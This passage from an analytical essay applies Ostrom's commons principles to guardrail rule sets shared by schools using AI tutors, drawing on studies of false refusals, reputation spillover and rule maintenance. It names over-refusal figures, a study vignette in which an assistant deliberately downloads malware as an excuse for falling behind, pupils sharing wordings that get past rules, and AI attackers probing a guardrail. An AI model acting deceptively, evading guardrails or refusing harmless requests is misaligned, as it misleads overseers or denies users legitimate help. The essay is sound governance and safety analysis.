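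The evidence is firmer for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers paid rewards for reports of security flaws, but by July 2025 only about 5 per cent of the reports were valid, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). The maintainers closed the programme in January 2026.

Better AI did not end the overload. By October 2026, curl's maintainer said that invented flaws had largely disappeared, but accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in large numbers, often hundreds of lines long. On the security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, different people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs. This duplication may be the more relevant warning for guardrails, because three hundred schools that ask similar models to find faults in the same 60 rules will probably find many of the same ones.

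AI can also do some of the reviewing. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the 2025 launch of GitHub's Copilot reviewer as a natural experiment. Reviews of human contributions became more efficient, but projects that adopted the tool also received many more contributions, and those from bots took longer to review and merge. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool increased the overall burden on maintainers. A more capable AI reviewer might do better, particularly if it could reject proposals without human approval. But Baltes and colleagues point out that total review time keeps growing with the number of contributions as long as a human has to approve any part of each one. Most projects seem to want a human involved. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a count of project policies in which 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted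 contributions and 74 per cent required human involvement.

Reviewers' time less clearly meets the other test for a common-pool resource, which is that people are hard to exclude. Reviewers can keep people out by closing the queue, as curl did with its rewards, but this stops good reports along with bad ones.

### The reliability of the rules

Adding rules to the shared set can make it less reliable for everyone, but ordinary use does not. A guard model that has checked a million replies is just as accurate on the next one.

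Suppose each school's tutor sends 10,000 replies a month, nearly all harmless. One school asks for a 61st rule, against discussing a local court case, and the rule wrongly blocks one harmless reply in a thousand. The school that wanted it loses about 10 replies a month. The other 299 lose about 2,990 between them and gain nothing. The new rule is like the extra animal in Hardin's example. The shared resource it uses up is the room for further rules before false refusals make the tutor annoying to use. Longer policies also made at least one general model less accurate in the DynaGuard team's tests, which would add to the damage.

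Two smaller kinds of depletion seem likely, though none of these studies measured them for guardrails. A pupil who finds a wording that gets past a rule can post it online, and it will then work in all 300 schools until somebody rewrites the rule. The test messages that reviewers use to check the rules can also become less informative, as benchmarks do, if the guard model's makers train it on them.

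### Tolerance of incidents

Suppose one school loosens its rule on medical questions, the tutor gives a pupil dangerous advice, and newspapers report it. The developer might then restrict medical answers in every school. The schools would have been sharing the developer's and the public's tolerance of incidents, although none of them had written that down.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of the American chemical industry, supports this idea. It found that one firm's accident harmed other firms too, and that this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. Barnett and King also note that, when they wrote, American regulators had approved no new nuclear plants since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An industry leader described the plant owners' position: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

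Barnett and King add that firms share a reputation in this sense only if observers cannot judge each one separately. Outsiders may punish a whole industry because they cannot tell its members apart, or because a common policy is easier to administer. The American government, for example, charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic dumps because it could not work out which firms had filled them.

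People seem to judge AI systems as a group. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. Readers of that version thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, whether chatbot or human, than readers of a neutral version did. In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs, but the human's misconduct did not lower opinions of humans.

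These results suggest that all companies with an AI product share the same public tolerance. The evidence comes from readers' questionnaire answers about invented stories, and it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether the readers would have wanted tighter rules.

The developer's tolerance is different, because the developer can usually see which school changed which rule and could restrict that school alone. Whether the schools share this tolerance therefore depends partly on how the developer responds.

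### When loosening a rule pays one user and harms the rest

A small model shows when shared tolerance leads to overuse. A user gains b by loosening a rule in its own settings. With probability p this causes an incident, after which the developer tightens the rules for all n users, and each of them loses L in useful answers. The user expects to lose pL and the group expects to lose npL. Loosening therefore pays the user but harms the group when

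pL < b < npL

If n = 300, p = 0.001, L = 1,000 and b = 5, a user who loosens the guardrail gains 5 and expects to lose 1, a net gain of 4. The group as a whole gains the same 5 but expects to lose 300, a net loss of 295.

If all 300 users reason the same way, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. Each user has gained 5 and expects to lose about 259, assuming the developer tightens the rules only once. Even then, no user has a reason to hold back. When everyone else has loosened a rule, a user who does the same raises their own expected loss by only about 0.74, compared with 1 at the start, because the developer may well tighten the rules anyway.

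The model assumes that users care only about average gains and losses, that they all lose the same amount, that incidents are independent, and that nobody else benefits when one user loosens a rule. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on L, the amount each user loses when the rules are tightened. If the developer merely reversed the loosened rule everywhere, each user might lose only 5, the group's expected loss would be 1.5, and loosening would be worth the risk. With these values of n, p and b, the conflict appears only when each user loses more than 16.7, over three times what the first user gained. The problem therefore depends on the developer or the public overreacting, which is quite believable given the history of nuclear power.

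Whether there is a commons problem also depends on spillover, the effect of one user's change on others. If the developer tightens the rules only for the user who caused the incident, the group's expected loss is pL, the same as the user's. Any loosening that is a net benefit to the user is then also a net benefit to the group, so there is no commons problem. But a little spillover is enough to create one. If every other user loses a fraction s of what the offender loses, the group's expected loss becomes pL(1 + 299s), which exceeds 5 once s is above about 1.3 per cent.

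Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, reached a similar result with a fuller model. Their N firms sell under one reputation, and buyers learn the average quality only after a delay. In the long run each firm settles at a quality where

p′(R) = (1 + rN/s) c′(q)

Here p′(R) is the extra price from a slightly better reputation, c′(q) is the extra cost of slightly better quality, r is the rate at which firms discount the future, and s is now the speed at which buyers learn. With r = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the bracket equals 1.1 for a single firm and 31 for 300 firms. The 300 firms stop improving when a slight improvement by all of them would still raise the price by 31 times the extra cost. Winfree and McCluskey apply this to apples from Washington State, where growers shared a reputation and the grading system rewarded colour, shape and size but not taste. Their result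 also no longer holds if buyers can trace a bad apple to its grower.

The simple model describes users who loosen their own settings but share the consequences. If the 300 schools instead vote on loosening one joint rule, each school weighs a gain of 5 against an expected loss of 259, so all of them vote no. In the pasture comparison, tolerance is the grass and the shared rule set is the village's grazing rules. Pollock is right that the rules are a public good, but they can protect something that users can exhaust.

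None of this includes the harm to the pupil who received the dangerous advice. That harm is just as great without spillover, even though the schools then have no commons problem among themselves.

### Guardrails as a shared burden

Users who loosen rules or add poor ones add something harmful to the commons rather than depleting it. In *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) study such cases as "negative commons", in which a community has to reduce a shared burden that its members add to. Their two examples are electronic waste and the Linux kernel, where contributors add improvements but also bugs, sometimes on purpose.

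The study compared both cases with Ostrom's eight principles. For Linux, it used policy documents and 53 email discussions from 2025 in which maintainers, who oversee parts of the kernel, rejected a proposed change. It found good evidence of all eight principles. For electronic waste, it examined the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on trade in hazardous waste, and ten articles on how various countries handle such waste. The treaty fell short on several principles, although some local schemes in Brazil and the Netherlands did better.

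Two cases are too few to show that the principles reduce shared burdens, and Zhou and Ianchenko did not measure how many bugs or how much waste either system prevented. Their main evidence that Linux succeeds is that it is widely used, which has many other causes. They also already knew which case was thriving when they looked for the principles in it.

The idea does describe a rule set well, though. Grass grows back if the herdsmen leave it alone, but a badly worded rule keeps blocking harmless replies until somebody removes it, just as a bug stays in the Linux kernel until somebody fixes it. The idea also suggests controlling what goes into the rule set. Schools with a joint rule set would need to inspect what each school wants to add, as Linux maintainers do with contributions, whereas fishing communities limit what each boat takes out.

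The change of name makes no difference to the loosening model, since Hardin had already applied the same arithmetic to pollution. Reviewers' time fits the older picture better, because contributors use it up. Zhou and Ianchenko also leave open whether the principles work for burdens that a community wants to eliminate completely. One such burden is help with making a bomb, which developers handle with fixed rules.

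### Drawing the boundary

Ostrom's first principle requires a clearly defined group of users and clear limits to the resource. Clear membership was one of the better-supported parts in the review of 77 cases. Hess and Ostrom distinguish common property, where a defined group can keep others out, from open access, where nobody can.

A rule set needs a boundary around some activities but not others. Hess and Ostrom list seven rights that people may hold in a knowledge resource, which might apply to the schools as follows.

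| Right | Counterpart in a shared rule set | Can everyone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reading the rules | Usually, though it helps people who want to get round them |
| Extraction | Copying a rule into one's own settings | Yes |
| Contribution | Proposing a rule or a test message | Only while reviewers can keep up |
| Removal | Withdrawing a rule one contributed | No, since other schools may rely on it |
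| Management | Changing the live version | No |
| Exclusion | Admitting or suspending members | No |
| Alienation | Transferring control of the set to someone else | No |

The first two rows show why open release does less damage than open access does in a fishery. Once OpenAI has published its Model Spec for anyone to reuse, or a guard model for anyone to download, it can hardly stop people from using them. It has little need to, because making a copy doesn't leave less for others.

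For the remaining rights, the group can draw up a list of members. Schools have names, addresses and contracts with the developer, so a suspended school cannot easily return as a different one. But if individual users need only an email address to open an account, they can return under a new name within minutes, or cast several votes. Organisations therefore make better members than individual users. In *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance*, Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) also recommend that a group define itself by its purpose and values. A group that maintains rules for tutoring teenagers would then have an obvious reason to admit a school and refuse a bank.

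Group boundaries drawn around whole organisations can exclude people who did nothing wrong. After researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted bugs to the Linux kernel, the project's leaders in 2021 banned everyone who used the university's email addresses. They also decided to undo all earlier changes from those addresses, including changes by people who weren't involved. A similar ban on a school would punish hundreds of pupils and teachers for what one administrator did.

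Baltes and colleagues suggest defining the boundary by contributions instead of people. A project would state what evidence a proposal must contain before anyone reviews it, such as a test that reproduces the reported bug. The same requirement would apply to everyone, since nobody can verify whether a contributor has disclosed all use of AI. For example, a school proposing a new rule might have to supply ten messages that the current rules handle wrongly and a hundred harmless ones that the new rule lets through. This approach is still a proposal, and AI could generate the test messages too. But reviewers could run the tests automatically, and a careless contributor would gain nothing by using a false identity.

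Linux already has something close to this. It has 6,773 contributors a year, far more than a typical village, and anyone may submit a change. The boundary holds because a maintainer must approve every change before it reaches the main version. Principle 1 therefore seems to carry over well to a live rule set and its reviewers, although the evidence comes from software projects rather than guardrails.

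The limits of the resource need more care. A school's private settings could make a shared rule ineffective, even though the sixty numbered rules look distinct from those settings. For example, a school that may not loosen the shared rule against writing graded homework could privately instruct its tutor to treat every essay as ungraded practice, so that the rule remained in force but had no effect. The Basel Convention had a similar problem when exporters began to label waste as "used goods". The group would have to say which private instructions may affect a shared rule, and the software would have to apply the shared rule last.

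Principle 1 fails for public tolerance. In experiments by Manoli and colleagues, people held one assistant's behaviour against AIs in general. If the public reacts this way to a real scandal, the 300 schools may suffer for the conduct of a company they have never heard of and cannot exclude. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it without guardrails can do the same damage. The schools can protect their standing with their own developer, which can tell them apart from others. With the public, their position is closer to that of Hardin's herdsmen, whose pasture was open to everyone.

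Limiting the group to users also leaves out some of the people the assistant affects. A pupil might get the tutor to write a humiliating story about a boy at another school. The boy has no account, and his school may not belong to the group, so he may have no say in the rules that failed to protect him. Hess and Ostrom found it much harder to define the community around a knowledge resource than around a fishery. The Basel Convention has a similar weakness, because its members are states and the informal workers who handle much of the world's electronic waste have no seat. Schools could at least accept complaints from outsiders and use them as test messages, just as software projects accept bug reports from people who have never contributed code.

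## Fitting rules to local needs, and sharing the upkeep

Once a group has settled who belongs to it, it needs suitable rules and people to maintain them. Under Ostrom's second principle, rules should fit local conditions and members should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. The review of 77 cases found good support for both parts.

The Swiss village of Törbel, with about 600 people, met both requirements by counting each household's cows. Households own their hay meadows privately but share the alp, the high summer pasture. In 1517 the village ruled that no citizen could send more cows to the alp than he could feed through the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting reports in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976) that the village still enforced this rule in his day. Winter feed came from a household's own meadows, so the rule limited the herds to what the local land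 could support.

The villagers count each family's cows as soon as the animals reach the alp, because the count determines the family's share of the summer's cheese and usually also the labour or money it owes for upkeep. According to Netting, the cattle owners together need only a few days a year to clear paths, rebuild pens after avalanches, clean springs and spread manure. The shares are proportional, so a household with more meadow gets more grazing and owes more work.

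Other communities chose different rules. Ostrom compared four irrigated districts in Spain that are fairly close together. Alicante has had a dam since 1594, so its farmers know roughly how much water there is and can bid for it at auction. Valencia had no such storage for most of its history, and its farmers take turns. Murcia and Orihuela have even less water and limit how long each farmer may keep his gate open. In all four districts, the farmers who receive the most water pay the most towards guards and maintenance.

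### One rule, two classrooms

Suppose a primary school persuades the other schools to adopt the rule "Do not discuss illegal drugs". The rule suits seven-year-olds, but in a biology class for sixteen-year-olds it blocks a question about how heroin affects the nervous system. The biology teacher needs something like "Explain how drugs affect the body, but not how to obtain or make them". *BARRED* (2026) starts from the general observation that an answer can be harmless in one deployment and a critical failure in another.

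Customisation lets a school fit a rule to its own needs by editing the wording, which a guard model will then apply. Two schools can use different versions of a rule at the same time, so local fit is even easier to achieve than in Törbel, where households needed a common grazing rule because their cows ate the same grass.

Rules can allow for these differences in two ways. Iqbal (2017) compared two lists of rules for getting past websites that turn away people with ad blockers. One list has a few broad rules and many exceptions, while the other has precise rules for particular websites. The schools could likewise keep one broad rule on drugs with an exception for biology, or write a separate rule for each kind of class. A broad rule covers situations nobody foresaw, but it causes false refusals for every class with an unusual need until somebody adds an exception.

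### What local fit does to errors

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Uber, reports the most direct measurements. The team gave one guard model increasingly specific instructions about four assistants, which handled office email and calendars, Slack messages, banking and travel. They tested each set of instructions on the same 2,000 messages.

| What the guard model received | Missed violations (of 996) | False refusals (of 1,004) |
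|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 249 | 37 |
| List of what the assistant may do | 99 | 37 |
| The same list, revised once | 47 | 36 |
| List of what it may not do | 488 | 87 |
| Revised list of what it may do, plus list of what it may not | 20 | 82 |

The team revised the list after studying errors on these same messages, so the drop from 99 to 47 could partly reflect tuning to the test. In a second check, the team split the messages in half. The first list missed 11.0 per cent of the violations in one half, and the revised list missed 4.8 per cent in the other, which the team had not used for the revision. Most of the gain therefore seems real, although about one in six of the messages written for the test duplicates another, and copies may appear in both halves.

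About half of the 996 violations were attempts at misuse, such as sending someone's files to a stranger. The rest were mostly requests outside the assistant's job, including many that another assistant should have accepted, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. These out-of-place requests made up about 212 of the 249 violations that the guard model missed when it had only a general description. With that description, it already caught 93 per cent of the attempts at misuse, so fitting the rules to each assistant helped mainly by specifying what that assistant was for.

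The biology teacher wants fewer false refusals, but the lists made almost no difference to those (37 before, 36 after). The team also used the lists to decide which messages were violations, so the test measured how faithfully the model applied a list and could not show whether that list suited the people using the assistant.

Violations would also be much rarer in a school than in this test. If 100 of 10,000 messages were violations, the revised list, at the same error rates, would catch about 95 of them, miss 5 and block 355 harmless messages. Uber reports that its live system wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent, which would mean fewer than 100 harmless messages blocked instead of 355, but it does not publish the counts behind this figure.

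Adding a list of forbidden requests caught 27 more violations but also blocked 46 more harmless messages. That isn't worthwhile for off-topic questions but probably is for self-harm. In its live system, Uber keeps a separate list of permitted requests for each assistant and one central list of attack patterns for all of them. Schools could divide their rules the same way, because attempts to trick a tutor are similar everywhere, while each school knows best what its own tutor is for. Sharing the lists would help attackers somewhat. In a further experiment, AI attackers did best when they had the exact list of permitted requests, but the guardrail still blocked over 85 per cent of their attacks.

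### Teaching a rule by example

Some distinctions are easier to illustrate than to define. A teacher may be able to tell acceptable questions about cannabis from unacceptable ones without being able to write a rule for it. Precedent-based guardrails therefore work from past decisions.

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, built a customisable guardrail for images. The user supplies a rule and 16 images, each marked as allowed or forbidden. An AI model describes each image, judges it and gives its reasons. If the verdict matches the user's mark, the software stores the image, the verdict and the reasons as a precedent. If not, the model criticises its description, writes a better one and judges the image again. When a new image arrives, the software finds the most similar precedent and gives the model that precedent's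 rule and reasons.

To test this, the team trained the system on ten kinds of rule and gave it 16 examples of an eleventh, repeating the test with each kind as the new one. The system scored 65.9 per cent on the new rule, using the same F1 scale as for DynaGuard earlier. LlavaGuard, a guard model trained on fixed rules, scored 49.2 per cent with the same data. The precedents helped the system catch about 65 of every 100 violations, compared with 36 for LlavaGuard, but a third of its alarms were false, compared with about a fifth of LlavaGuard's.

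Every method became less accurate when it had to apply all eleven rules at once. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 58.4 per cent with written rules, and from 77.1 to 72.6 per cent with precedents. This could matter for a set of 60 rules, although the experiment used images and its models are now old.

Past decisions help with text too. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which rule, if any, a post broke. Showing it similar past decisions raised its score by 12 points in large Reddit communities, 5 points in another Reddit test and 22 points on Facebook's rules. A small school would have fewer past decisions of its own, so it might gain less.

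Schools could avoid this by sharing their examples. *Case as Judge* (2026) classifies new content by a vote among similar past cases, and the label on each case depends on the policy in force. A shared library could hold the heroin question once, labelled "allow" for biology classes and "block" for primary schools. Somebody would have to revise the labels whenever a school changed its policy.

### The cost of many versions

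Local versions multiply the work of testing. Suppose each version of a rule needs 110 test messages. Software can run them quickly, but a person has to decide the right verdict for each message, and that verdict differs between schools. If all 300 schools had their own version of the drugs rule, people would have to decide 33,000 verdicts. At ten seconds each, that is about 92 hours of work for one rule out of 60. *SafePyramid* (2026), a research test of similar scale, pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies, which contain 61,699 rules in total.

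The schools also cannot test a few versions and assume that the rest will work. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model on policies of 1 to 100 rules. The model judged 89.3 per cent of cases correctly on the team's own test but only 71.8 per cent on the DynaGuard project's test. *UniGuard* (2026) added one collection of policies to a small model's training. The model's score on that collection rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two other tests barely changed. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model trained on a single extreme policy then called every image safe and scored zero under all the other policies. Training with reinforcement learning instead produced a more adaptable model from the same data.

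Those failures come from training. A school that copies a written rule also faces a simpler problem, which is that the guard model may apply the rule perfectly in a classroom where it does not belong. Two existing techniques could help:

- *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) judges the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. Schools could run the heroin question through the primary and biology versions in the same way.
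- Uber first runs a new set of rules in "shadow mode", in which the software records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. A school could do this with a copied rule for a week and have a teacher read the messages on which the old and new rules disagreed.

### Who maintains EasyList

The closest long-running example of a shared rule set is EasyList, a public list of text patterns that ad blockers use to decide what to remove from web pages. Rick Petnel started it in 2005. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 173 million devices used it by January 2019, and counts 27 editors over nine years.

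Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018) found in *Who Filters the Filters* that five people had made 77 per cent of the changes, although the project's forum had more than 6,000 registered members.

These few people added rules much faster than they removed them. Over nine years the list gained 124,615 rules and lost 52,146. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days and found that about 90 per cent of the rules they tested never matched anything. They did not test the rules that only hide parts of a page, which make up 44 per cent of the list. They also visited only a few pages per site, from American servers and without logging in, so some of the rules that never matched may work elsewhere, but probably not most of them.

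Dead rules took up limited space on iPhones, which accepted at most 50,000 blocking rules. EasyList alone used about 40,000, leaving little room for the extra regional lists that people browsing in other languages need. Many regional lists were also less well maintained than those for widely spoken languages, according to research cited in *Blocked or Broken?* (2022). Fitting rules to local needs can therefore make it harder to share their upkeep. For example, a school that teaches in Welsh may need several rules of its own and find few other schools willing to help maintain them.

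Mistakes in EasyList can break ordinary websites. Digiday reported that changes to the list had disabled the buy buttons on one shopping site and the video player on Animal Planet's site. Alrizah and colleagues used archived web pages to reconstruct 570 false blocks. More than half had lasted over a month before anyone reported them, but once an error was reported, editors took about two days on average to correct it. Of the EasyList problems studied in *SINBAD* (2024), 18 per cent took several attempts to repair.

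The editors' own rules caused about 65 per cent of the false blocks, mostly because they were too broad. The other 35 per cent arose when web designers chose names that matched an existing rule. About 11 per cent of the faulty rules came from mergers with other lists. Copied rules can therefore misfire, but it is unclear from this figure whether they do so more often than other rules.

Schools could find it even harder to discover false refusals, because a pupil whose question is blocked will probably rephrase it or give up. However, anonymous and newly registered users filed 57 per cent of the EasyList false-block reports that the researchers could link to a correction. This suggests that many people will take a few minutes to report a problem, even if very few will maintain a list for years.

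EasyList also shows that a shared rule set can survive without proportionality. Nearly all its users contribute nothing, yet it has lasted for two decades, probably because free-riders don't use the rules up. Unequal work instead leaves outdated rules in place and slows the discovery of errors, so proportionality seems to matter more for the quality of a rule set than for its survival.

### Dividing the work

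Törbel's cow count measures both benefit and burden, because a cow gives its owner cheese but also eats the grass and wears down the paths. A rule set has no obvious equivalent, because the schools that benefit most from the guardrails may not create the most work. A school with 2,000 pupils may rely on the standard rules and create almost no work, while a school with 100 pupils may ask for ten special rules. It would be fairer to charge each school partly by its number of pupils and partly by the number of rules it adds.

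The charge could be small. If reviewing takes 150 hours a month, as in the earlier example, and a reviewer costs €40 an hour, the bill is €6,000 a month, or an average of €20 per school. EasyList cannot easily collect such a fee because anyone can download the list, but schools that already have a contract with the developer could pay it with their subscription.

Schools could also contribute labour, for example by testing two proposals from other schools for each one they make. Ostrom describes Japanese villages that kept accounts of every household's share of communal work and accepted few excuses besides illness and family tragedy. Testing rules is harder to check than clearing a path, because a careless tester who approves everything looks much like a careful one who found no faults. In Törbel, the association hired herdsmen for the summer, and the cattle owners did the yearly repairs.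 The schools could similarly pay skilled reviewers and ask teachers only to report errors.

*LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail designed to learn from occasional user corrections, some of them mistaken. It periodically updates a memory of lessons from these corrections, without changing the underlying guard model. It applies a broad lesson only when enough reports support it, and uses narrower rules where similar cases have received different verdicts. A teacher could then help maintain the guardrail by pressing a button to submit a correction.

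AI can take over more of the drafting. *AutoFR* (2022) generated ad-blocking rules automatically to reduce the volunteers' work. Uber uses software that groups errors and proposes changes, though a person reviews every new version before it takes effect. Automatic drafting does not help remove old rules, and could make rules accumulate faster.

Expiry dates would help with that. Each rule could lapse after a year unless a school renewed it and updated its test messages. But disuse alone would be a poor reason to delete a rule. Suppose a rule prevents something that happens once in 10 million replies, and the 300 schools together produce 3 million replies a month. Over 74 days, the length of the EasyList study, we would expect about 0.73 cases, so the chance that the rule never fires is e^−0.73, or about 48 per cent, even though it may be the most important rule in the set. An expiry date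 should therefore prompt somebody to review the rule, and rules about self-harm should stay in force until that review is complete.

Snyder and colleagues suggested keeping EasyList's rarely used rules but checking them in the background after the page has begun to load. This made their ad blocker 62.5 per cent faster and kept over 99 per cent of its coverage. Schools could do the same with a rule on tone, but a background check would come too late for dangerous advice, because the pupil would already have read it.

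### When the developer pays

The developer could pay for all of this. Proportionality is a reason for it to pay at least some, since it benefits from fewer incidents and gets free information from the schools' error reports about how its product fails. Who should pay is hardly an issue at Uber, where the same company pays for the guardrails and owns the assistants.

Ad blocking shows how money can influence a rule set. *SoK* (2025) recounts the criticism Adblock Plus drew for letting certain advertisements through in exchange for payment from advertisers. An AI developer has less reason to want gaps in the rules, but its priorities still differ from those of the schools. It would probably rather fix a missed violation that could reach the newspapers than a false refusal that annoys one biology class. If it employs the reviewers, it can set their priorities without voting on the rules.

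The control a developer gains by funding the upkeep depends on the terms. A developer that pays a fixed share of subscription income into a fund run by the schools has less influence than one that lends its own staff and can recall them. The schools are also in a stronger position if they can afford to take over the upkeep themselves. At €20 a month per school, they probably could, provided they had kept their own copies of the rules and test messages.

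## Who decides on changes to the rules

Under Ostrom's third principle, most of the people who live under a set of rules can take part in changing them. The review of 77 cases found fairly good support for this principle.

*Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) draws on Ostrom's research to argue that participation helps institutions adapt to local conditions, which central planners often know little about. The same should be true of guardrails. If a rule on drugs blocks a biology teacher's lessons, she will notice long before the developer does. Participation can also make people more willing to obey rules, but that matters less when software enforces them whether or not people agree.

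It is less obvious who should take part. If 300 head teachers vote, perhaps 150,000 pupils have no say in rules that affect them. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) states the principle as a right of "those affected by rules", which would include the pupils. Each school could at least consult a panel of teachers and older pupils before voting.

### Three kinds of power

Taking part in changing the rules can mean several things, and they give users very different amounts of power:

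- **Setting one's own rules.** A school edits its own settings, and no other school's tutor changes.
- **Proposing changes to shared rules.** A school suggests new wording, and somebody else decides whether to adopt it.
- **Casting a binding vote.** The schools decide together, and the developer has promised in advance to enforce the result.

Customisable assistants let users set some of their own rules, and most developers accept suggestions. Binding votes are rare, and a developer may have the legal power to overrule one. A company can therefore offer many settings and feedback forms while making every decision about the shared rules itself.

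Frey and colleagues criticise this kind of participation, arguing that designers of online communities have often valued user involvement mainly because it makes rules seem legitimate. Suggestion boxes and non-binding polls can do that without giving users any power, so a designer with this motive has no reason to go further. Frey and colleagues want digital institutions to have a "constitutional layer" of rules about who may change the other rules and how. For the schools, this layer would state who can propose a change, who votes, how many votes it needs and when it takes effect.

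### When the schools need a vote

Suppose the shared rules stop the tutor from discussing violent scenes in literature. Of the 300 schools, 180 want to loosen this rule because they teach *Macbeth*, and 120 want to keep it because their pupils are eight years old. A binding majority vote would loosen the rule everywhere and overrule 120 schools. Requiring a two-thirds majority would block the change and overrule the other 180. If each school chose its own setting, no school would be overruled.

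Separate settings are better here because a *Macbeth* lesson in one school does not affect the others. A vote is worth holding only when one school's setting affects other schools. In the model of shared tolerance described earlier, for example, each school gains by loosening its own rule on medical questions but would vote against loosening it everywhere.

Some decisions also affect everyone because the schools share one budget and one team of reviewers. Each school cannot choose its own order for the reviewers to test proposals, or its own list of members.

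Default settings are a borderline case. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) calls a model's defaults "powerful", and many schools will probably never change theirs. If the tutor starts with the looser rule on violence and 40 of the 120 primary schools never look at the settings, those 40 will have a rule they did not want. The schools could sensibly vote on the default, and any school that disliked the result could still switch.

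### Majorities, quotas and vetoes

The schools need a voting rule for decisions with spillovers. Suppose they consider letting the tutor write stories about living people. This would help with lessons on political satire, but pupils could also use it to humiliate children at other schools. If 180 schools would each gain 5 and 120 would each lose 10, a simple majority would adopt the change even though the group would lose 300 overall (900 − 1,200).

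A higher threshold can prevent this. Let a share q of the schools gain g each, and let the rest lose l each. The change benefits the group when

qg > (1 − q)l, or equivalently q > k / (1 + k), where k = l / g

The right threshold is one half if opponents lose as much as supporters gain (k = 1), two thirds if they lose twice as much, as in this example, and three quarters if they lose three times as much.

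The schools will rarely know k, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its own losses. They could still set different thresholds for different subjects, such as a simple majority for how reviewers spend their time and two thirds for loosening a safety rule. But a high threshold also keeps bad rules in place. If the 180 supporters gained 10 each and the 120 opponents lost only 5 each, the group would gain 1,200 overall, but a two-thirds requirement would block the change.

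No realistic voting threshold protects a few schools when they bear all the harm. Suppose 20 of the 300 schools teach pupils who communicate with picture symbols, and someone proposes that reviewers stop testing rules for those symbols. The other 280 schools would each gain 1 unit of benefit from the time saved, while the 20 would each lose 20 units. The group would lose 120 units overall, but 93 per cent of its members would have reason to vote yes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls this risk the "tyranny of the majority" and recommends combining preferences in more sophisticated ways than a simple count.

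Quotas reserve places for particular groups. On a committee of 30, the 20 schools would have two seats in proportion to their numbers, and a quota might give them five. They would still lose by 25 to 5 if everyone else voted for the change, but their representatives could explain how it would affect their pupils, which some of the 25 might not have considered. Quotas therefore help much more when the majority is uninformed than when it has different interests.

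A minority veto would protect the 20 schools by letting them stop the proposal, but fewer proposals would pass as more groups received the same right. If six groups each had a veto and each independently objected to a fifth of all proposals, only 26 per cent would pass (0.8⁶). If each of the 300 schools had a veto and independently objected to 1 per cent, about 5 per cent would pass (0.99³⁰⁰). Vetoes also favour groups that like the existing rules, so a group harmed by a rule already in force needs a way to have it suspended or reviewed.

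### An experiment with shared prompts

*Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) compared versions of these arrangements on an AI model. It seems to be the most direct attempt so far to apply Ostrom's principles to the instructions that users give a model. It concerns prompts, which steer an answer while the model writes it, rather than guardrails that check the finished answer.

Community groups in Montréal wrote 443 prompts about streets, parks and transport. They included organisations for older people, disabled people, immigrants, women and LGBTQ+ people, along with neighbourhood associations. Mushkani expanded the collection to 3,317 prompts by removing duplicates, paraphrasing, and adding scenarios. Each prompt carried a record of which group wrote it, which place it concerned and what value it was meant to promote. Mushkani then compared three regimes:

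- **Open:** anyone with a verified account can add prompts, and moderators remove only spam and unsafe material.
- **Curated:** maintainers fill quotas for each group and topic, and accept only prompts that pass a public checklist.
- **Veto-enabled:** the curated rules apply, and organisations that represent a minority can also flag a harmful answer. This suspends the prompt behind it until somebody has reviewed it, and there is a right of appeal.

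Mushkani tested the regimes by having a model choose between left-leaning, right-leaning and compromise options on contested questions of city planning. The baseline was a strongly opinionated prompt written by a single author. Reviewers from six groups rated how satisfied they were with the results.

| Regime | Compromise answers | Average satisfaction (out of 7) | Average time to fix a harmful answer |
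|---|---|---|---|
| Single opinionated author | 24% | 4.35 | – |
| Open | 48–52% | – | 30.5 hours |
| Curated | 48–52% | 4.92 | 11.8 hours |
| Veto-enabled | 48–52% | 5.48 | 5.6 hours |

The doubling of compromise answers is weak evidence about the effect of shared governance, because the baseline prompt was deliberately opinionated. In the open regime, the software picked one prompt at random from the collection, and a single participant may well have written it. The improvement could therefore come from replacing an opinionated prompt with an ordinary one. A moderate prompt by a single author would have been a better comparison.

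The open regime also produced most of the gain. Even if it had the lowest figure in the range, 48 per cent, it would account for 24 of the 28 points between the baseline and the best result, leaving at most four for quotas and vetoes. Mushkani also tried having the model combine several groups' prompts and propose a compromise, but this gave about 51 per cent, no better than the rest.

More compromise is not always better, either. Mushkani warns that excessive neutrality can prevent action, and a city has to decide whether to build a cycle lane. For a rule about pupils who mention self-harm, a compromise between telling a teacher and keeping quiet would be worse than a clear decision.

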